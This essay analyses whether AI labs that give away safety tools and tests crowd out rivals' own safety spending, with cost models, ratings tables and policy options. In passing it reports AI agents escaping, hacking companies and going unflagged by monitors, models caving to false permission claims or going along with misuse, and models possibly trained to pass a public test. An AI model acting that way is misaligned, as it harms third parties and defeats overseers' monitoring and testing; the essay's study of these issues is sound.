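Meta's researchers built on Petri, which was free to use, for the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026). They wrote roughly 1,400 scenarios to test the limits of Meta's own rules for the model and ran them through Petri. When two rules conflicted and one answer was clearly right, the model got it wrong 8.9 percent of the time. When only one rule applied and the question was how far it reached, the model was wrong 0.7 percent of the time. In most failures, the model gave the right answer and defended it, then abandoned it late in the conversation, often because someone falsely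 claimed to have permission. The study took a good deal of work, and Petri made that work more worthwhile, but the researchers might have spent just as long on a different project without it.

According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Anthropic based Petri on Inspect, free testing software from the AI Security Institute, a public body. Anthropic used this free work to build another safety tool and then gave that away too, which is about the best response a provider could hope for. But Anthropic is one of the more careful labs, so its response is weak evidence of how less careful labs would behave. xAI's audit tool is also derived from Inspect, but the Grok 4.20 model card doesn't mention Inspect, so a search of model cards will miss some of the free work that developers rely on.

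OpenAI has given away a method for training a model to reason about the rules for refusing a request before it answers. Another of its free methods trains a model to give a safe answer where it can, instead of a flat refusal. xAI reports that it trained Grok 4.20 with techniques similar to both. xAI still had to write its own rules, produce the training data and pay for the computing power, so a free training method leaves a rival with more to do than a finished test does.

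Competitors also use one another's tests. xAI ran Anthropic's test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong, and OpenAI's MakeMeSay, in which one model tries to trick another into saying a codeword. Meta ran two Google DeepMind tests, one of which measures how well a model can act without anyone noticing, and Anthropic's Agentic Misalignment, which tests whether a model will harm the organization it works for. Other tests come from researchers outside the competing labs. Meta tested its first Muse Spark model with PropensityBench, which University of Maryland researchers developed with outside partners, according to UMIACS's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New Multimodal AI Model* (2026).

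The use of free safeguard models is harder to trace. These small models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, screen users' requests and a chatbot's answers. xAI reports that its filter blocks almost all direct requests for restricted chemical and biological knowledge, but does not say whether the filter draws on anyone else's work.

### Who built the tests

The table compares the safety tests in the Grok 4.20 card with those in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), which came out four months later. It counts the parts of LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, as one test, and counts an outside test as outside even if xAI modified it. It leaves out the audit tool because xAI built it on top of Petri.

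| Model | Tests from outside | Of those, from competing labs | Tests built in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 (April 2026) | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| Grok 4.6 (August 2026) | 9 | 0 | 11 |

Most of the ten outside tests xAI used in April came from universities, nonprofits and specialist testing companies. Competing labs supplied two of them, along with the basis for xAI's audit tool. One lab's decision to publish a test may therefore change very little about what a lab that lags on safety spends, because that lab already has plenty of other free tests.

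If crowding out were occurring, one would expect the number of in-house tests to fall, but it rose from 3 to 11. This count is a poor measure of effort, though, because one test might take an afternoon to write and another six months. xAI may also have had some of the 11 in April without reporting them. In one case, an in-house test seems to have replaced a competitor's. The August card has an internal sycophancy test with the same basic design as Anthropic's, in which the user supplies misleading information along with the question.

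xAI's model cards soon stopped including the alignment audit. In April, the audit found that Grok 4.20 went along with misuse in 32 percent of cases when an operator's instructions encouraged it, twice the rate for Grok 4. The contents list of xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, from July, has no alignment audit, and neither does the August card. xAI may still run the audit privately, but a provider that looked only at the April card would have counted a success without knowing that the later cards left the audit out.

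xAI still uses both kinds of test. When it announced its next model in September, SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) cited its own test of hacking requests and an outside company's biosafety test.

Meta's tests are harder to sort because its researchers often rework other people's. Its main test of resistance to harmful requests combines cases from a public test with Meta's own. Reviewers cut another public test, AgentHarm, to the 108 requests that broke Meta's rules. Two outside companies, Scale AI and Gray Swan, ran their own private tests. Meta could rework other people's tests only because it had people who understood them, so its use of free work depended on its own safety spending.

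Meta's results also improved quickly on Agentic Misalignment, a test that its competitor Anthropic published in 2025. Lower scores are safer, and the first Muse Spark scored 47.7 in the spring, while Muse Spark 1.1 scored 1.1 in July. The free test may have exposed a problem that Meta then worked hard to fix, which could be crowding in. But because the test was already public, Meta could also have simply trained the model to pass it, and the scores alone don't show which happened.

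### What the rival would have done otherwise

A lab could list many outside tests whether it responded to free safety work by spending less on safety, the same, or more, so a long list does not show that the lab is free riding. Suppose a lab's model card lists ten free tests, and two employees run them. The table gives three histories that would lead to the same card.

| Without the free tests | With the free tests | Change in the lab's safety staff |
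|---|---|---|
| Five employees would have built the lab's own tests | Two employees run the free tests, and three work on capabilities | −3 (crowding out) |
| Two employees would have written content rules and tested nothing | The same two also run the free tests | 0 |
| Nobody would have worked on safety | The lab hires two people to run the free tests | +2 (crowding in) |

The first lab has lost three safety employees. The other two labs would have tested nothing, but now test their models in ten ways. Only someone who knew the lab's plans could tell which history was true.

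xAI's earlier behavior offers a hint. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, described how the company launched that model in July 2025 with no model card, although it said it had tested the model internally. All ten of the outside tests in the Grok 4.20 card were already public by then. So free tests weren't enough to make xAI publish safety results at launch, and something else must have changed its mind by the following April.

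This suggests that xAI did little safety testing of its own, so another lab's free work could displace little. But if xAI ran extensive tests in 2025 without publishing them, it had more to cut than outsiders could see.

*On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that if careful labs stopped sharing their safety work, less careful ones might have to build their own safety teams to satisfy regulators or the public. Those teams would understand the work better, and the labs would have fewer resources left for capabilities. This implies that sharing crowds out rivals' safety teams. The argument holds only if somebody forces the less careful labs to do the work, and in July 2025 nobody forced xAI to publish a model card before it launched Grok 4. The essay presents this effect only as a possible benefit of secrecy, and sets it against duplicated research and models that could have been safer.

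### Staff, publications and ratings

Direct data on safety effort are very poor. The Grok 4.20 card omits the number of people who tested the model and the computing power they used. Available estimates of labs' research computing don't separate safety from other work. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team in the first half of 2026, but outsiders can easily miss a team that publishes nothing.

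Counts of published papers have the same problem, because a lab's publication policy affects them as much as its research does. The essay on closed-door research quotes former OpenAI employee Calvin French-Owen, who wrote in 2025 that most of the company's safety work went unpublished. It also cites a Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had begun holding back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. If a lab that published two safety papers a month applied such a delay to all of them, it would publish none for six months. An outsider might attribute the drop to a competitor's free tool, even though the lab's research had not changed.

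Independent ratings cover several developers at more than one date. The table compares overall scores, out of 4.3, from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and its summer 2026 index.

| Developer | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
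| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |

The three leaders' scores barely changed, while the average for the other five companies fell from 1.08 to 0.84. The gap widened while free safety tools were spreading, as it would if those tools had led the five to do less safety work of their own. But the scores are experts' opinions, based mostly on public evidence, and the index went from 35 indicators to 37 between the two editions. The experts may also have expected more of every company as models became more capable.

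The scores don't show that developers that used Petri did better, either. xAI had already published its Petri-based audit when its score fell by almost half. Meta's score rose, but the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, five weeks before Meta published the report on Muse Spark 1.1.

None of the three Chinese developers in the table has published a safety framework. The institute thinks their grades mostly reflect China's regulations rather than the companies' own initiative. Alibaba Cloud did better than expected on safety tests and disclosed more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. If a company does only what the law requires, a free tool may just let it meet the requirement more cheaply, and crowding out could be nearly complete. If the law doesn't cover a danger, such a company probably already spends nothing on it.

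### Did Anthropic's safety policy lead others to adopt one?

The best case for crowding in is the spread of safety frameworks. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the precautions it would take if its models had dangerous abilities. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. In February 2025 Meta published one and xAI released a draft. If Anthropic's example led these companies to run safety tests and build safeguards they would otherwise have skipped, it crowded in a lot of safety work.

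Imitation plausibly explains the frameworks' common design, and perhaps OpenAI's quick response, but governments were also pressing labs to publish. Britain asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks in time for the Paris summit in February 2025. Meta and xAI both released theirs that month. A California law requiring large developers to publish a framework took effect on January 1, 2026, and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) is dated the day before.

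These dates suggest that deadlines influenced the later adopters more than Anthropic's example did. But deadlines weren't enough by themselves, since Mistral and Z.ai made the same promise in Seoul and, according to the Future of Life Institute, neither has published a full framework. The labs could also have been reacting to the same events, such as the rapid improvement in models in 2023.

Anthropic's policy may still have had an effect through governments. Officials who wanted companies to make safety promises could point to an existing one, and it is easier to ask for something a competitor has already done. If so, a policy that rivals could have ignored became a requirement. This would be crowding in by a route that none of the models of rival labs includes, but nobody has shown how much the policy influenced officials.

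It also matters whether a framework makes a company spend anything. A rival can write one fairly cheaply, partly from free material. xAI's framework refers to American and international standards and to practices from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute criticizes xAI's procedures for not connecting dangerous test results to release decisions. A framework like that may only protect the company's reputation.

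Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control, has had more visible consequences. Before releasing Muse Spark 1.1, Meta judged that without safeguards the model might count as high-risk for chemical and biological weapons and for cybersecurity. It then added safeguards to bring the risk below the framework's limit. This may be the clearest public case of a framework leading to safety work at a company that started late. But Meta was about to sell outside developers access to this family of models for the first time, and would probably have wanted some of those safeguards anyway.

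Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all since softened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approach dangerous limits, and the Future of Life Institute notes that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as the voluntary system starting to erode before governments have replaced it.

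A careful lab's example doesn't seem to have prevented the retreat from firm promises. In April 2025, OpenAI gave itself room to relax its requirements in response to a competitor, while Anthropic still had a firmer promise. Anthropic dropped that promise in early 2026. As in the weakest-link rule, conditional promises also give the least careful lab more influence, because it can release all the others from their promises by racing ahead.

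An AI developer can make a weaker promise and still act cautiously. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed another escape by its AI agents and paused training for the second time in three months, showing more restraint than its written commitments alone would have suggested.

### Safeguards that labs have but don't use

Models of crowding out mostly assume that a rival uses the free safety work it receives, but labs don't always use even the safeguards they already have. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a briefing in which Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said that AI models inside labs often haven't been through much safety testing, and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed".

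OpenAI has acknowledged that it deliberately turned off its safeguards for the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic has also acknowledged that its Claude models hacked three companies during tests that lacked the monitoring it uses for the public versions of those models.

Labs have a good reason to turn off some safeguards in a test, because they learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. xAI and Meta also measure dangerous abilities with safeguards off for this reason. The reason doesn't apply to monitoring, because watching a model doesn't make it refuse. Monitoring can still fail, though. OpenAI's own report on the Hugging Face incident showed that its monitoring didn't flag what the agents were doing.

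These labs had built the safeguards, and their staff knew how to use them. A rival that downloads someone else's tool must first make it work with its own models, so it has more reasons to leave the tool unused. The worst outcome would be a lab that cancels its own project because a free tool exists and then never uses that tool. Suppose a lab had planned to spend 10 on monitoring its internal models. If it cancels the project and uses a free monitor only on its public chatbot, it cuts its safety spending by 10 and leaves its internal models unmonitored.

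A model card is unlikely to reveal this, because it mostly describes the version customers get. Chan warned that published tests may not represent how labs have used their models.

### How to measure the crowd-out rate

Anthropic released Petri to everyone on the same day, so there is no comparison group of developers without it. To measure how a free tool affects safety spending, a study would need some labs to get the tool before others, and spending figures for all of them.

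Starting a year before the first free safety tool comes out, developers could give an independent auditor quarterly figures for the staff hours and computing power they spend on each safety problem. The auditor would publish only averages. Researchers would then pair developers of similar size and past safety spending, and toss a coin to decide which one in each pair gets the new tool at once and which waits six months. They would toss again for each later tool.

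Suppose there are six pairs, and a frightening incident happens just after the first tool comes out.

| | Safety spending before | Safety spending six months later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs that get the tool at once | 10 | 11 | +1 |
| Labs that wait | 10 | 14 | +4 |

The incident raised spending by 4 at each lab, and the tool reduced it by 3. Without the labs that waited as a comparison, the tool would appear to have raised spending by 1. Across six labs, the reductions total 18, so if the tool cost the provider 10, the crowd-out rate is 1.8.

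With six pairs, this result could easily be luck. If unrelated events typically move the gap between two paired labs by about 4, the average over six pairs has a margin of error of about 4, which is larger than the effect. With 24 pairs, the margin would be about 1.7. The Future of Life Institute rates only nine leading developers, so a study with 24 pairs would have to include smaller companies or repeat the experiment with several tools. Smaller companies might respond differently, and repeated tests of the same companies provide less information than tests of new ones.

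The labs that wait must not know that the tool is coming, or they might stop their own work and wait for it. If both groups cut their spending by 3, they would spend the same amount, and the study would find no crowding out even though every lab had reduced its spending. Secrecy is hard to arrange because staff often move between companies, and the tool itself could leak to the labs that are waiting.

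The auditor would also need to find out whether the money a lab saved went to other safety problems or to capabilities. So the study should record total safety spending, release dates and scores on safety tests that the developers haven't seen.

A six-month wait for a tool that could prevent a disaster would be hard to justify. Researchers could avoid the wait by releasing the tool to every lab at once and choosing at random which labs get engineers to help install it. This would answer a narrower question, because it would measure only the effect of making a free tool easier to use.

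Researchers could compare each company's hiring for different kinds of safety work without the labs' cooperation. Petri's release in October 2025 reduced the work needed for alignment audits but not for tests of biological knowledge. If job advertisements for alignment auditing then fell relative to those for biology testing at many companies, and the reverse happened after somebody released a free biology tool, crowding out would be a likely explanation. This method would miss staff who changed projects without changing jobs, who may be most of the people a free tool affects.

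## When help defeats its purpose, and which forms of help avoid it

A lab can work out how high the crowd-out rate would have to be for sharing its safety work to do more harm than good, even if no one has measured the actual rate. That threshold depends on how useful the work is to a rival and on what the rival does with the money it saves.

### The break-even condition

Let each unit the provider gives be worth q units of the rival's own safety work, and let it displace d of those units, so that d is the crowd-out rate. If the rival moves the freed money to capabilities, each freed unit adds harm equal to losing another k units of safety work. The net effect of each unit given is

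q − d − dk = q − d(1 + k).

The gift backfires if the rate d is greater than q / (1 + k), which is about 0.67 when q is 1 and k is 0.5. With those values, the substitution model's rate of 0.8 for a single rival gives a net effect of −0.2 per unit given, so a gift of 10 does as much harm as cutting safety work by 2. The rate of 0.31 for a rival with private returns gives about +0.54. The laboratory games' range of 0.44 to 0.84 gives between +0.34 and −0.26, so it is unclear whether such a gift helps.

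For a finished tool that several labs use, the condition depends on how many of them would have built it themselves. If six labs use the tool and three would have built it, the gift adds six tools' worth of safety work and displaces three. With a k of 0.5, the net effect is 6 − 3 × 1.5 = +1.5. If five would have built it, the net effect is −1.5. At this k, the net effect is negative when more than two thirds of the labs that use the tool would have built their own.

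### Why k is hard to estimate

To estimate k, a provider has to compare the danger added by a little more capability spending with the danger removed by a little more safety spending. According to Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's *Racing to Safety*, AI labs spend tens to hundreds of times more on capabilities than on safety, which makes a low k plausible. If a lab spends 10 on safety and 1,000 on capabilities, moving 1 unit from safety to capabilities cuts safety spending by 10 percent and raises capability spending by 0.1 percent. If equal percentage changes affect danger equally, k is 0.01, and an ordinary gift backfires only when crowding out is almost complete.

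In Gan's main scenario, labs put ten times as much computing power into capability research as into safety. The model's figures imply a k of about 0.1, which makes the break-even rate 0.91. But this leaves out how competitors respond. If two other labs each match the rival's extra unit of capability research, the harm triples, so k rises to 0.3 and the break-even rate falls to 0.77.

A k of 0.5 is therefore fairly pessimistic, but not absurd. The true figure is probably higher for the leading lab, where extra speed brings new dangers closer, than for a lab two years behind, which mostly repeats what others have done. If the rival spends the freed money on lowering its prices, k may be close to zero.

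A gift with a positive net effect can still be a poor use of the provider's money. At the experimental average of 0.64, with a k of 0.5, a gift of 10 is worth only 0.4. A provider that built the tool just to give it away would do far better to spend the 10 on making its own models safer. Even if it had already built the tool for itself, and writing instructions and answering questions would cost 1, publishing the tool would cost more than the gift is worth. At a rate of 0.31, the same gift is worth about 5.4, so the provider should publish a tool it already has but shouldn't build one just to give away.

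### Five alternatives to a finished tool

The table applies the condition to the substitution model's careful rival, which spends 20 on safety, and to the laggard, which spends 2. Each gift costs the provider 10, k is 0.5, and the match adds half a unit for every unit a rival spends.

| Form of help | Response it prevents | Main cost | Net effect at the careful rival | Net effect at the laggard |
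|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished tool | None | Frees money for capabilities | −2 | +7 |
| Work no rival would fund | Substitution | Rivals may ignore it | +5 | 0 to +5 |
| Tool that needs the rival's own effort | Closing the safety team | Laggards can use little of it | +3.3 | +1 |
| Matching the rival's spending | Substitution, and waiting for free help | Somebody must check the spending | +10 | +1 |
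| Release on condition of disclosure | Reputational cover | Some rivals will refuse | −2, plus the effect of disclosure | +7, plus the effect of disclosure; 0 if it refuses |
| Withholding | Every response to the gift | Rivals go without | 0 | 0 |

A rival can't cut spending it never planned, so *work no rival would fund* has a d of zero. But a lab that sees no value in a line of research may not value the results either. The table assumes that the work is worth half as much as the rival's own (a q of 0.5) to a lab that uses it, and nothing to a lab that doesn't.

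A *tool that needs the rival's own effort* gives the rival a reason to keep its safety researchers. The figures in the table come from the earlier example of research that is moderately hard to use. The difficulty helps at the careful rival, which would otherwise have cut its spending by 8, and hurts at the laggard, which can use only a small part of the gift. With one rival of each kind, the two forms do about equally well, at +5 for the finished tool and +4.3 for the harder one. With a k of 0.1, the finished tool is clearly better, at +9 against +5.4. Deliberately making a tool hard to use is therefore worthwhile only if the provider is quite sure that freed money is dangerous.

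*Matching* makes safety work cheaper for the rival instead of replacing it. In the logarithmic model, the careful rival still spends 20 and the provider adds 10, for a total of 30. A gift of 10 would have raised the total only to 22. A laggard that waits for help gets nothing, because the provider pays only for work that the laggard also pays for.

The effect of matching depends on how the rival values safety. A rival that wants exactly 20 units of safety work would spend 13.3, let the match supply 6.7, and put the savings into capabilities, which is full crowding out. A rival could also relabel capability work as safety work to collect the match. Lending staff may reduce that risk compared with paying cash. If the provider lends one safety engineer for every two that the rival assigns to the same problem, its engineer can see whether the rival has really assigned them. The provider can match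 only with something it can withhold, such as staff or computing power, so matching doesn't work for published findings.

Under *release on condition of disclosure*, the provider licenses a tool only to labs that publish how many people work on safety, which tests they ran and what they did about the failures. A hospital could then tell the lab with sixty safety staff from the lab with two. The disclosures would also supply some of the missing data on the crowd-out rate. However, a laggard can refuse the terms. If three laggards would each gain 7 from an unconditional release and one refuses, disclosure has to add at least 3.5 at each of the other two for the conditional release to do as well. A lab like xAI, which already had ten outside tests to choose from, has little reason to accept conditions for an eleventh. A provider that fears a disaster will also find it hard to keep withholding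 the tool from a lab that won't disclose, as in the Samaritan's dilemma.

### The case against secrecy

*Withholding* scores zero in the table, which is better than a finished tool's score for the careful rival but much worse than its score for the laggard. Withholding also has drawbacks that the break-even condition leaves out. Independent researchers choose projects partly by guessing what the labs are already doing. *On closed-door AI safety research* warns that they may neglect an obvious problem because they wrongly assume a lab is working on it. And if a less careful lab wins the race, its system will lack whatever the careful labs withheld.

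A lab that claims to withhold research for the sake of safety may also have other motives. According to the essay, it may want to be known as the only safe lab, to have a head start when regulation tightens, or to avoid criticism for not using a method it finds too expensive. The essay cites a 2025 study in which Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people working on self-driving cars and found that the interviewees saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage, not as something to share for the public good. A company with that view could use the crowding-out argument as a respectable excuse for withholding research. A lab that relies on the argument should at least be able to name the rival that was about to do the research.

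The essay accepts that labs should keep some safety work private, such as ways to get around the safeguards of a model already on the market and safety research that would help other labs build more capable models. Sharing that kind of research adds danger directly, so it can backfire even if d is zero. To distinguish these exceptions from hoarding, the essay proposes that auditors read a lab's unpublished safety research in confidence and certify labs that share enough of the rest.

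### Paying for safety work together

In a joint project, rivals share the cost. In the earlier example, a safety project cost 14 and was worth 12 to each of four labs, so none would fund it alone. If they split the cost equally, each pays 3.5 and has a net gain of 8.5. A lab could still pay its 3.5 and cut 3.5 from its other safety work, so an agreement prevents crowding out only if it covers each lab's total safety spending.

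Labs already fund some research together. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, which supports independent researchers. The forum's members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A lab outside the forum can use whatever those researchers publish without paying. Felstead also suggests labs could pool computing power for safety tests, which would help smaller labs and make it harder for any lab to drop the tests when computing power runs short.

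On September 15, 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Lehane compared this to airlines helping one another with safety. The report doesn't specify who does the work or who pays for it.

The three companies also have the three highest scores in the Future of Life Institute's ratings. If they share costs, they may stop free riding on one another. But anything they publish together can still displace safety spending at Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers, just as free work from a single lab would.

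### Antitrust limits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, America's main antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal, and judge most others by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that an agreement to pause development is a hard case because it can look like competitors agreeing to restrict output. Uncertainty about the law can be enough to deter companies from working together. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public, and Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason.

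Three days after Lehane's announcement, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements and doesn't allege that their safety concerns are fake. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, which the complaint uses as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the companies' talk of antitrust has also made many people suspect ulterior motives.

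Although the suit is about speed rather than sharing safety tools, it points to a legal advantage of plain gifts. A lab can publish a tool without agreeing to anything with a competitor, but matching and conditional release both need an agreement. The forms of help designed to prevent crowding out therefore carry more legal risk than plain gifts, which are most prone to it.

Congress could reduce that risk. Under an existing law on joint research, courts already weigh the benefits of a qualifying project, and companies that lose a case can pay actual damages instead of triple damages. The law excludes agreements that restrict output, and Felstead proposes a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger. Congress could also draw on the 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without antitrust liability. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed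 similar protection for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Their bill would reduce the legal risk of sharing information, but it might not protect an agreement that each lab keep up its own safety spending, because that goes beyond exchanging information.

### The White House accord

A common rule can limit crowding out by requiring every lab to do safety work of its own. The closest thing American developers have is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which five of them and Nvidia signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that the accord asks developers of the most advanced models to set up:

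1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. Companies should also make sure that their models don't hack other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

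The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord may change less than it seems to, because the companies had already adopted several of its practices (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*).

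It has since gained some deadlines, with December 31 set for the companies to hire outside auditors and dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that officials from the administration's AI task force met with all six companies.

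Whether such a rule prevents crowding out depends on what the auditors check. If a rule required the careful rival to spend at least 18, it could cut only 2 instead of 8 in response to a gift of 10. Total safety work would rise to 28, and with a k of 0.5 the gift's net effect would be +7 instead of −2. The accord sets no minimum for spending. Its auditors check whether the controls work, so a company can pass with free tools.

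That is sensible if the tools are good, since nobody benefits when labs pay twice for the same work. But if the standard stays the same, each new free tool lets the companies meet it for less. The careful rival already has 20 units of safety work, so a standard of 20 would let it use a gift of 10 and spend only 12. If the standard rose to 28 when the tool came out, the rival would have to spend 18. The regular meetings could raise standards in this way, although the companies attending them would have to pay for it. In Gan's model, the accord also doesn't slow the race.

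### Insurance and taxes

Insurance could make a laggard pay for the risk it creates. Suppose a laggard considers dropping safety work that costs it 8 because a free tool is available. If the tool doesn't fully replace the work, and dropping it would add 10 to expected claims, a well-informed insurer would raise the premium by 10. That is more than the laggard would save, so it keeps doing the work. If the tool does fully replace the work, expected claims don't rise and the laggard can save the 8. The insurer would therefore penalize crowding out only when it raises risk, which a minimum spending rule can't do.

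*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recommends that governments require a few major AI developers to insure against catastrophic risks, which ordinary policies usually exclude. The insurer would preferably be a mutual, a single specialized company that the developers own together. The article also recommends barring developers from using a pure captive, an insurer that a company sets up to cover only itself. A mutual could also pay for safety research and recover the cost through premiums. If the research costs 10 and premiums are proportional to expected claims, a laggard that accounts for 60 percent of those claims pays 6.

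An employee of an AI insurance company wrote the article, though the company didn't fund the research. The proposal's main weakness is that the insurer would have to price disasters that have never happened. It would also have no reason to charge for losses above the policy's limit, and a catastrophe could exceed any limit. Insurance creates its own moral hazard, so the insurer has to inspect labs closely enough to offset it.

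Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would use the tax system instead. Their plan includes a tax credit for AI safety research and incentives for customers who buy secure products. It would also take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work. The credit works like a match funded by taxpayers. With a 30 percent credit, the careful rival in the logarithmic model still spends 20 of its own money but does 28.6 units of safety work. The laggard would do about 2.9 units instead of 2, so the recovery of tax benefits, rather than the credit, would make it pay a substantial share.

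The tax credit makes safety research more profitable without making capability research less so, which should make it easier to pass in a country that sees AI as a race with China. For the same reason, it does little to slow capability research. It also rewards companies for calling their research safety research. A lab that makes a loss has no tax to reduce, so it benefits only if the government pays the credit in cash.

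### Does the risk of neglect cancel the reason to help?

Some would say that giving away a safety tool defeats its purpose, which is to reduce harm, if the provider expects its rivals to neglect safety and speed up so much that more people come to harm. On this view, it doesn't matter that the rivals made that decision, because the provider could foresee it and the people who face the extra risk never agreed to it.

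The opposite view also starts with the public, who haven't been careless. A rival's bad behavior therefore doesn't weaken their claim to help from a lab that could easily protect them. A lab that withholds a tool to pressure a rival into taking safety more seriously is using the public's safety as leverage. On this view, the rival is responsible for any neglect, but the lab still has a duty to help and should choose a form of help that doesn't encourage neglect.

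These positions agree whenever a form of help does more good than harm, because then even someone who cares only about results has a reason to give it. For example, a lab that finds a dangerous flaw in a rival's released model can tell the rival privately. People are already at risk, and a warning about one flaw is unlikely to make the rival close its safety team.

The duty to help is hard to defend when every available form of help would backfire, because the duty rests on the public's claim to protection. For example, five of six other labs may be about to build a safety tool. If they would spend the money saved by getting it free on capabilities, publishing it now could leave the public less safe. But the provider would need good evidence of the other labs' plans, and it could still publish the tool once the five had built their own. The sixth lab would then benefit, and publishing would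 displace almost no safety spending.
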